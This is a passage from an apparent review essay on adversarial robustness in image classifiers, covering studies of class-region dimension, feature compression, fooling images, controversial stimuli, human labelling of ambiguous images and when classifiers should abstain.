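Two different photographs nearly always differ by more than eight brightness steps at some pixel, so test images generally lie outside the cubes around the training images. Yet the best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked test images. Trained networks don't behave arbitrarily outside the cubes, because the same parameters determine their output inside and outside. If a classifier did behave arbitrarily there, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell warn, adversarial examples would probably be easy to find.

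The two-input example makes this clear. The worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the correct score by $\epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, so the adversarial loss for the cat at (1, 0) is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(w_1 - \epsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2})}\big)$$

The ordinary loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, but this one falls as $w_2$ shrinks towards zero. With 3,000 normal coordinates, it penalises all 3,000 leftover weights at once. One cat and one truck can therefore correct the classifier throughout the tube, even though their two balls fill almost none of it. The volume calculation limits what anyone can guarantee from labels inside the balls alone, but not what a network can learn from them.

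Real networks don't extrapolate as well as this linear one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained networks on 450 points from two parallel squares, with a radius of 1. Attacks with perturbations smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the perturbation required shrank as the codimension grew. Raising the number of points to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, mostly at low codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors with only 450 points. The noise defence on Squiggles similarly weakened when the images had more pixels.

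Another of their bounds is also less restrictive than it looks. A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces, and it needs many of them to separate two concentric spheres while keeping its distance from both. For spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a network needs at least $10^{147}$ linear regions to withstand perturbations of 0.075, half the theoretical maximum. But a network with $N$ hidden units can have up to $2^N$ regions, so the bound rules out only networks with fewer than about 490 units.

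The tube also depends on how one measures distance, which is a more lasting difficulty. On the same two spheres, the boundary that best resists changes limited by straight-line distance runs halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The boundary that best resists changes limited per coordinate comes within 0.033 of the inner sphere in straight-line distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary is the most robust for every distance. They cite the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against changes limited per pixel. Its accuracy fell to 35% under attacks limited by straight-line distance and to 0% under attacks limited only by the number of pixels altered.

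### How many dimensions a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues studied how trained networks behave in the space that training doesn't cover. They sampled a class's perceptual manifold by adjusting images of uniform random noise until the network's confidence in the class exceeded 90%.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_i$ of the samples along their principal directions:

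$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The first estimate is 3 for three equal variances, but only 1.4 for variances of 10, 1 and 1. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. This estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the large values in the table are lower bounds.

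| Images | Pixel-space dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Class of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Class of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Class of an ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
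| "A photo of a bedroom", according to CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The link between higher robust accuracy and lower dimension across 18 CIFAR-10 networks also appeared in a smaller set of ImageNet networks. Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation of adversarial errors, that each class's region is so large that every image is close to it, with a formula for the average squared distance from a random point $x$ to a randomly placed ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ with $d$ dimensions in a $D$-dimensional pixel space:

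$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathcal{E}\|^2 \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, since the squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. The second is the remaining gap if the ellipsoid's typical radius $R$ is too short to reach the point. In simulations with large ellipsoids, the squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension.

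The formula explains less than it seems to. Its first term is 510 for a class with 10 dimensions and 470 for one with 250, so the most robust networks should already be almost as hard to attack as networks with natural-sized classes, but attacks still fool them on about a quarter of test images. The scale is also wrong, because a standard attack has a squared length of at most 3, far below 50. Dimension alone doesn't bring a region close either, since a ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of about 468 from a typical random point.

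### Starting from noise

The measured dimension may mostly reflect the noise the search started from. Uniform noise varies equally in all $D$ coordinates, and $N$ samples of it have a participation ratio of about $D/(1+D/N)$. For a million noise images with 3,072 coordinates, this is about 3,063. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples and measured about 3,060 for the ordinary network, so their search had barely changed the noise. The figure is then just another way of saying that every class is a tiny step away from noise, and doesn't explain why.

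The search method also partly produces the link between dimension and distance. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from the starting noise to the class was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional classes and fell towards zero for the highest. If a search ends after a tiny step, its samples must keep nearly all the dimensions of the starting noise. Only a longer search can give the samples a common structure that lowers the dimension.

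Starting the search elsewhere could give a completely different result for the same network and class. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on natural test images, so a search that starts from cat photographs classified with that confidence stops immediately. The samples are then the photographs themselves, which have a participation ratio of about 10. Both the photographs and the altered noise belong to the network's "cat" region, but neither sample represents all of it.

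The confidence threshold complicates the comparison between networks too. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on the test images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes many real images of cats. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant would change which inputs pass the threshold without changing any labels, so the measured dimension could change while robust accuracy stayed the same.

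The problem is worse for CLIP, which has no fixed classes. It scores how well an image matches a text, with a maximum score of 1. Salvatore and colleagues required a score of 0.6, but natural images typically score about 0.3 for a simple description, and white noise scores about 0.25. The CLIP regions they measured therefore contain few, if any, ordinary photographs of the thing described.

They also gave CLIP a string of random letters as the description. The set of images that matched it had practically the same dimension as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom", and the images in both sets looked like noise. They take this as further evidence that CLIP's regions fill nearly all of pixel space. The result would also be expected if the samples inherit their dimension from the starting noise, because the description would then hardly matter.

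Two other results support their account. The distances they measured from natural images of other classes were slightly shorter than those from noise, and strongly correlated with them, so the classes are close to natural images as well as to noise. They didn't report the dimension of these samples. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples from the three lowest-dimensional classes, with participation ratios between 80 and 140, also looked like a horse, a dog and a deer.

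Low dimension doesn't seem to be necessary for substantial robustness, though. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had classes with participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, and its samples were unrecognisable. Keeping classes away from noise also doesn't guarantee robustness near photographs. Stutz and colleagues' fading-confidence network rejected all the attacked noise images, but it misclassified most of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs it accepted.

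### An earlier study found the opposite correlation

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured similar regions without starting from noise. Fort and Ganguli co-wrote both studies, but the later one doesn't cite the earlier one.

The 2022 method relies on the fact that two flat surfaces in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, for example, an infinite line usually meets an infinite plane but misses another line. Fort and colleagues started from a training image of another class and searched for the target class by moving only along combinations of $m$ random directions. They estimated the region's dimension as $D - m^*$, where $m^*$ is the smallest number of directions with which the search typically reaches a probability of 50% for the target class.

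For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, the regions for all ten classes had more than 3,000 dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class from a photograph of another. The high dimension therefore doesn't come only from starting at noise. But this method, too, mixes dimension with closeness, because it measures how wide a region looks from the starting image, and a nearby region looks wider than a distant one of the same shape.

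Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional classes generally performed better. They trained networks of 11 widths from 15 random starts each. Networks with higher-dimensional classes lost less accuracy when the test images contained random noise or any of 15 common corruptions. Wider networks and networks with more training images also had higher-dimensional classes, while networks trained on shuffled labels had lower-dimensional ones. The exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

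Both correlations can hold, because the studies compared different networks and different kinds of robustness. The 2022 tests applied random or common corruptions to networks without adversarial training. A large "cat" region helps such a network keep recognising a noisy cat, but a large "truck" region gives an attacker more ways to make it classify the cat as a truck. The later study tested 18 networks, ranging from ordinary to highly robust, with attacks that searched for the worst perturbation. Dimension alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a network is robust.

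The studies also disagree about natural images. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, which would be about the same as for the most robust networks, whereas Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. But Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions capture 90% of a class's variance, which means the participation ratio, as defined above, can be at most $98/0.9^2 \approx 121$. They may have used a different definition, and the figure of about 10 is more plausible.

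### Fragility without a low-dimensional manifold

High dimension can make a network fragile even if the data vary in every direction. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024; ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues compare networks with a classifier that picks the class of the nearest data point, which they take to be the best possible classifier.

In one of their examples, each input starts as a list $z$ of $d$ values, each +1 or −1, and the last value is the label. A fixed random matrix $A$ mixes these values into an input $x = Az$. The label determines whether the last column of $A$ is added or subtracted. That column has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the label has a large effect on the input.

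A linear network can use very little of that trace. To output exactly the right label for all $2^d$ inputs, it must ignore the other $d-1$ columns, which leaves it only the one direction at right angles to all of them. The last column's component along that direction is typically less than 1. A perturbation whose size doesn't grow with $d$ can therefore flip the label, even though the two classes are at least a constant times $\sqrt{d}$ apart. Relative to the best classifier, robustness falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about $1/55$ for $d = 3072$.

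Gao and colleagues call this feature compression and measure it by the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the direction to the nearest example of another class. In the two-input example with weights (2, 5), the nearest truck lies along the horizontal axis, so the cosine is $2/\sqrt{29} \approx 0.37$. The shortest attack on the cat is therefore 0.37 times the distance to the ideal boundary.

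They tested the prediction on linear networks with 12-dimensional inputs. Of 50 training runs, 20 fitted all the data, and 18 of those ended with weights close to the ones the theory assumes. In these 18, the predicted ratio averaged 0.33 and the measured ratio 0.36. To extend the analysis to nonlinear networks, they use a local approximation and estimate the effect of dimension by treating gradients as random vectors, which gradients in trained networks may not resemble. The proof therefore establishes one cause of fragility but doesn't show that it is the root cause in image classifiers.

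The example also shows that better coverage isn't always enough. The training points already determine the linear network, so it can't also fit correct labels on all the inputs around them. Only a more flexible network could use those extra labels.

### Lowering the dimension on purpose

None of the developers of the 18 networks had set out to lower the dimension of the classes. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, tried something related. They reserved a separate block of a network's internal features for each class and penalised activity outside it:

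$$L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j \in O_y} h_j^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $O_y$ is the set of features outside the block for class $y$. With 512 features and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, each class gets five features. The trained networks used fewer features per image. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they withstood random noise and one-step attacks better than ordinary networks, but did no better under a 20-step attack.

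This is only weak evidence against the dimension hypothesis, because Samanta and colleagues reduced the dimension of the features, not of the region in pixel space. Even if all 507 other features had to be exactly zero for a CIFAR-100 image of one class, that would impose only 507 conditions on its 3,072 pixel values. An attacker could generally still change the image in about 2,565 dimensions without activating any of those features.

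## Is there a right answer to specify?

Training a classifier on more of the input space is useful only if someone knows the correct output there. The correct output is in little doubt near the data manifold. Farther away, it might be whatever people see in the image, or whichever output harms the classifier's users least. It may also be that no output there is more correct than another.

### Fooling images

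Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced fooling images, which a network labels with high confidence although people see nothing recognisable in them. They made the images with an evolutionary algorithm that stores the most confidently labelled image for each class. The algorithm makes small random changes to a stored image, and if the new version gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's stored image, the new version replaces it. One version of the algorithm changed pixels individually and produced images that looked like static. The other evolved a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and produced regular patterns.

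Both versions fooled an MNIST network into 99.99% confidence. Static was less effective against an ImageNet network, with a median confidence of only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. With patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many patterns contained a trace of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". Nguyen and colleagues explain that the algorithm only has to produce features that distinguish a class, not the whole object.

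Nguyen and colleagues then tried to specify the right output by retraining the networks with an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST this didn't help, even after 15 rounds of breeding new images and retraining. On ImageNet the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. People had bred these pictures with the same kind of formula as the fooling images, by choosing the ones they liked. Nguyen and colleagues count the 45 answers as correct, but they would be errors if the extra class meant "shows nothing recognisable" rather than "drawn by such a formula".

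More than a decade later, images that Salvatore and colleagues made from noise still fooled ordinary networks and CLIP. When they used robust ImageNet networks, some of the images began to show recognisable textures and parts of objects.

### Whether people find them meaningless

People can match many fooling images to the network's label if they have a list of labels to choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the patterned images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and asked which label the network had chosen. They picked the network's label 74% of the time.

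The result depends heavily on which alternatives people are offered, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). When people chose between the network's label and three random ones, they agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images tested. When the alternatives also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had picked its labels from 1,000 classes with over 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues also made static-like images with a gradient attack, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

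Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier that must pick from a fixed list can't express the difference, and neither could the people in these experiments. Their choice of "volcano" therefore doesn't establish that "volcano" is the right label.

### Images that divide two models

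*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a way to test models without deciding the right answer in advance. A controversial stimulus is an image to which two models give clearly different answers. At least one model must be wrong, whatever the right answer is, and people's judgments can show which.

Suppose that model A should detect a 7 and model B a 3. Starting from noise, the method adjusts the image $x$ to maximise

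$$\min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\ 1-p_A(3 \mid x),\ p_B(3 \mid x),\ 1-p_B(7 \mid x)\,\}$$

Each model gives every digit a separate probability. These needn't add up to one, so a model can detect several digits or none. If model A gives 0.9 for "7" and 0.05 for "3", while model B gives 0.8 for "3" and 0.1 for "7", the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues kept images with a score of at least 0.75.

They made 720 such images, each from a pair of MNIST models that disagreed about it, using nine models in all, and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each digit was present and, like the models, could choose several digits or none. When both models were ordinary discriminative networks, the images were generally meaningless to people, which is evidence against both models. One of these networks had also been trained on images without digits, but still detected digits in meaningless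 images.

When an ordinary network and a generative classifier detected different digits in an image, people almost always saw the one the generative classifier detected. This is probably because a faint pattern is enough to change an ordinary network's answer, whereas the generative classifier requires a visible shape. A generative classifier with a separate model of each digit best predicted people's ratings overall. In a second experiment, with 60 people and seven CIFAR-10 models, the best predictor was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution.

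Neither result makes these models a substitute for human judgment, because no model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. On ordinary digits alone, the generative classifiers did worse than discriminative networks. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the hybrid wasn't clearly better than adversarially trained networks.

### Robust networks compared with people

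Golan and colleagues made controversial images, which are images that two networks classify differently, but when the networks were adversarially trained, people often couldn't recognise the images. A network trained only to tell objects apart may handle such images badly and still draw the line between lions and dogs where people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an image generator to make controversial images that each contain an object-like form.

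They used four robust ImageNet networks: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image they assigned one class, $A$, to the first network and another, $B$, to the second. An evolutionary search then adjusted the generator's 128 random inputs and the mixture of the two classes to minimise

$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x)$$

This approaches zero only if the first network is nearly certain of $A$ and the second of $B$. The search doesn't rely on gradients, which can be uninformative.

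The experiment used six pairs of networks and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car. The eight classes form 56 ordered pairs, and three images for each combination of network pair and class pair made 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so every image received ten judgments. They chose between the two networks' labels and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

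| Prediction of a person's choice | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on its own disputes | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| Each of the four networks, on disputes between the others | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust networks, average | 67.3 |
| Another person | 81.3 |
| Majority of the other nine people, on each network's disputes | 85.0 to 86.8 |

The figures in the first row would average 50% whatever people had answered, because the two networks give opposite answers on every image, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. If one network matches 60% of the choices, the other must match 40%. The same is true of the images on which all ten people agreed and of the choices marked "certain". The four networks also stayed close to 50% on these.

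People's answers could have made one network stand out, however. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences followed one of the four networks, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own disputes, so the other three would have to average about 38%. In the actual experiment, no network stood out. The most uneven split within a pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, which could be due to chance. When Reznik and colleagues also considered confidence, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people weakly, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

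The 17 further networks provide independent evidence, because Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make or select the images. Their scores ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, so even the best was well below the 81.3% agreement between two people. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, and the more robust ones didn't match people noticeably better. These figures don't show how often networks and people disagree in general, because the researchers searched for images that divide robust networks. The further networks also had similar training to the original four and may share some of their errors.

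Reznik and colleagues explain the gap by noting that adversarial training gives no direct guidance on where class boundaries should lie more than 4/255 per pixel from the training images. A network can therefore meet its robustness target and still draw the boundary between lions and golden retrievers where people wouldn't. A larger radius wouldn't necessarily help, because the label copied from the training image can then be wrong, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits.

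They suggest generative objectives as one possible remedy, since these might also constrain a classifier's output where adversarial training doesn't. They base this partly on Golan and colleagues' results and partly on a 2024 study in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators made errors similar to people's. No one has yet tested whether such classifiers would draw boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

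### The limits of human labels

People's agreement on these images makes human judgment a plausible standard for them, but the experiment probably overstates how clear the right answer is. Participants could say they were guessing, but they couldn't answer "neither" or "both". Someone who found an image slightly more like a lion than a race car had to answer "lion", even if they would never have called it a lion unprompted. Golan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting a separate rating for each class.

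In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) collected people's judgments of blended images to use as training labels. They showed 81 people blends of two CIFAR-10 images, named the two classes and asked for the proportions. MixUp's labels change linearly with the blend, but people's median answers followed an S-shaped curve. On average, people judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird. When eight people could choose from all ten classes, they sometimes saw a third class in a blend.

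Collins and colleagues then trained networks on 7,000 ordinary images and 2,070 blends. They measured the cross-entropy between the networks' outputs and labels from many people on ordinary test images, where lower is better. It was 1.65 with MixUp's labels, 1.78 with people's average proportions, and 1.48 when the labels also reflected how unsure people were. Softer labels may account for part of this gain, because the test labels also record disagreement between people. People can't label every blend, since MixUp makes new ones in every batch. Collins and colleagues also labelled new blends automatically, using a curve fitted to people's answers, but the result was practically the same as with MixUp.

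People can even give useful answers about noise. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) generated random values for the features that a vision system computes, turned them into images and asked online workers whether they saw a given object. They averaged the features of the images in which people reported the object and subtracted the average for the rest. The difference worked as a crude detector for real photographs, with an average precision of 23.8% for televisions, compared with 2.6% for chance.

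But the answers differed between countries. When asked to find sports balls in noise images, workers in India tended to pick out red ones and workers in the United States orange or brown ones. Vondrick and colleagues suspect this is because cricket balls are red, while basketballs and American footballs are orange or brown. If such answers determine the correct label for a noise image, that label depends on who is asked.

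Most of the far region lacks even this kind of answer. Almost every possible image is static, and people would see nothing in it without a list of labels or an object to look for. They would presumably agree on "none of these", but that description of the image doesn't determine whether a classifier should give equal probabilities, raise an alarm, ask for help or fall back on a default.

### When the answer depends on the use

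*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which an image has a right answer only if people agree on it unanimously. The classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker may submit any image, but wins only if every human judge sees one of the two objects and the classifier names the other. The classifier may abstain on any attack, but must label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly.

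Under the contest's rules, calling static a bird isn't a mistake, because no judge would say that it shows a bicycle. A confident label on static is harmless there, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that someone might get past a security camera's face recognition by presenting a noise pattern instead of a face. There may be no reason to prefer one output over another if the input never reaches the classifier or the output has no consequences.

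Chow's rule sets the threshold for abstaining by how heavily errors and abstentions are penalised. In the form given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error has a penalty of 1, abstaining has a penalty of $c$, and the classifier names a class only when that class's probability is above $1-c$.

The rule assumes that one of the classes is correct. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so if $c$ is 0.6, the rule never abstains, even on static. But if users count any label on static as an error, the loss is 1 for answering and only 0.6 for abstaining. Applying the rule far from the data therefore requires an estimate of the probability that no class is correct, as well as the losses.

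A classifier can safely abstain when asking the user again takes little effort. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that cannot reliably tell who should receive a private message. Asking for confirmation takes the owner a few seconds, whereas a confident mistake could send the message to the wrong person.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much trouble hesitation can cause. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Axios'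 *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen taxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

The same problem affects any classifier that hands difficult inputs to a person, although a driverless taxi is far more than an image classifier and its designers had planned for dark signals. One request is easy to handle if someone is free to answer it, but thousands at once can overwhelm the people answering. Since unfamiliar inputs often arrive together, as they did when the signals failed, a fixed penalty $c$ for abstaining can make it look like the best option when it is most burdensome.
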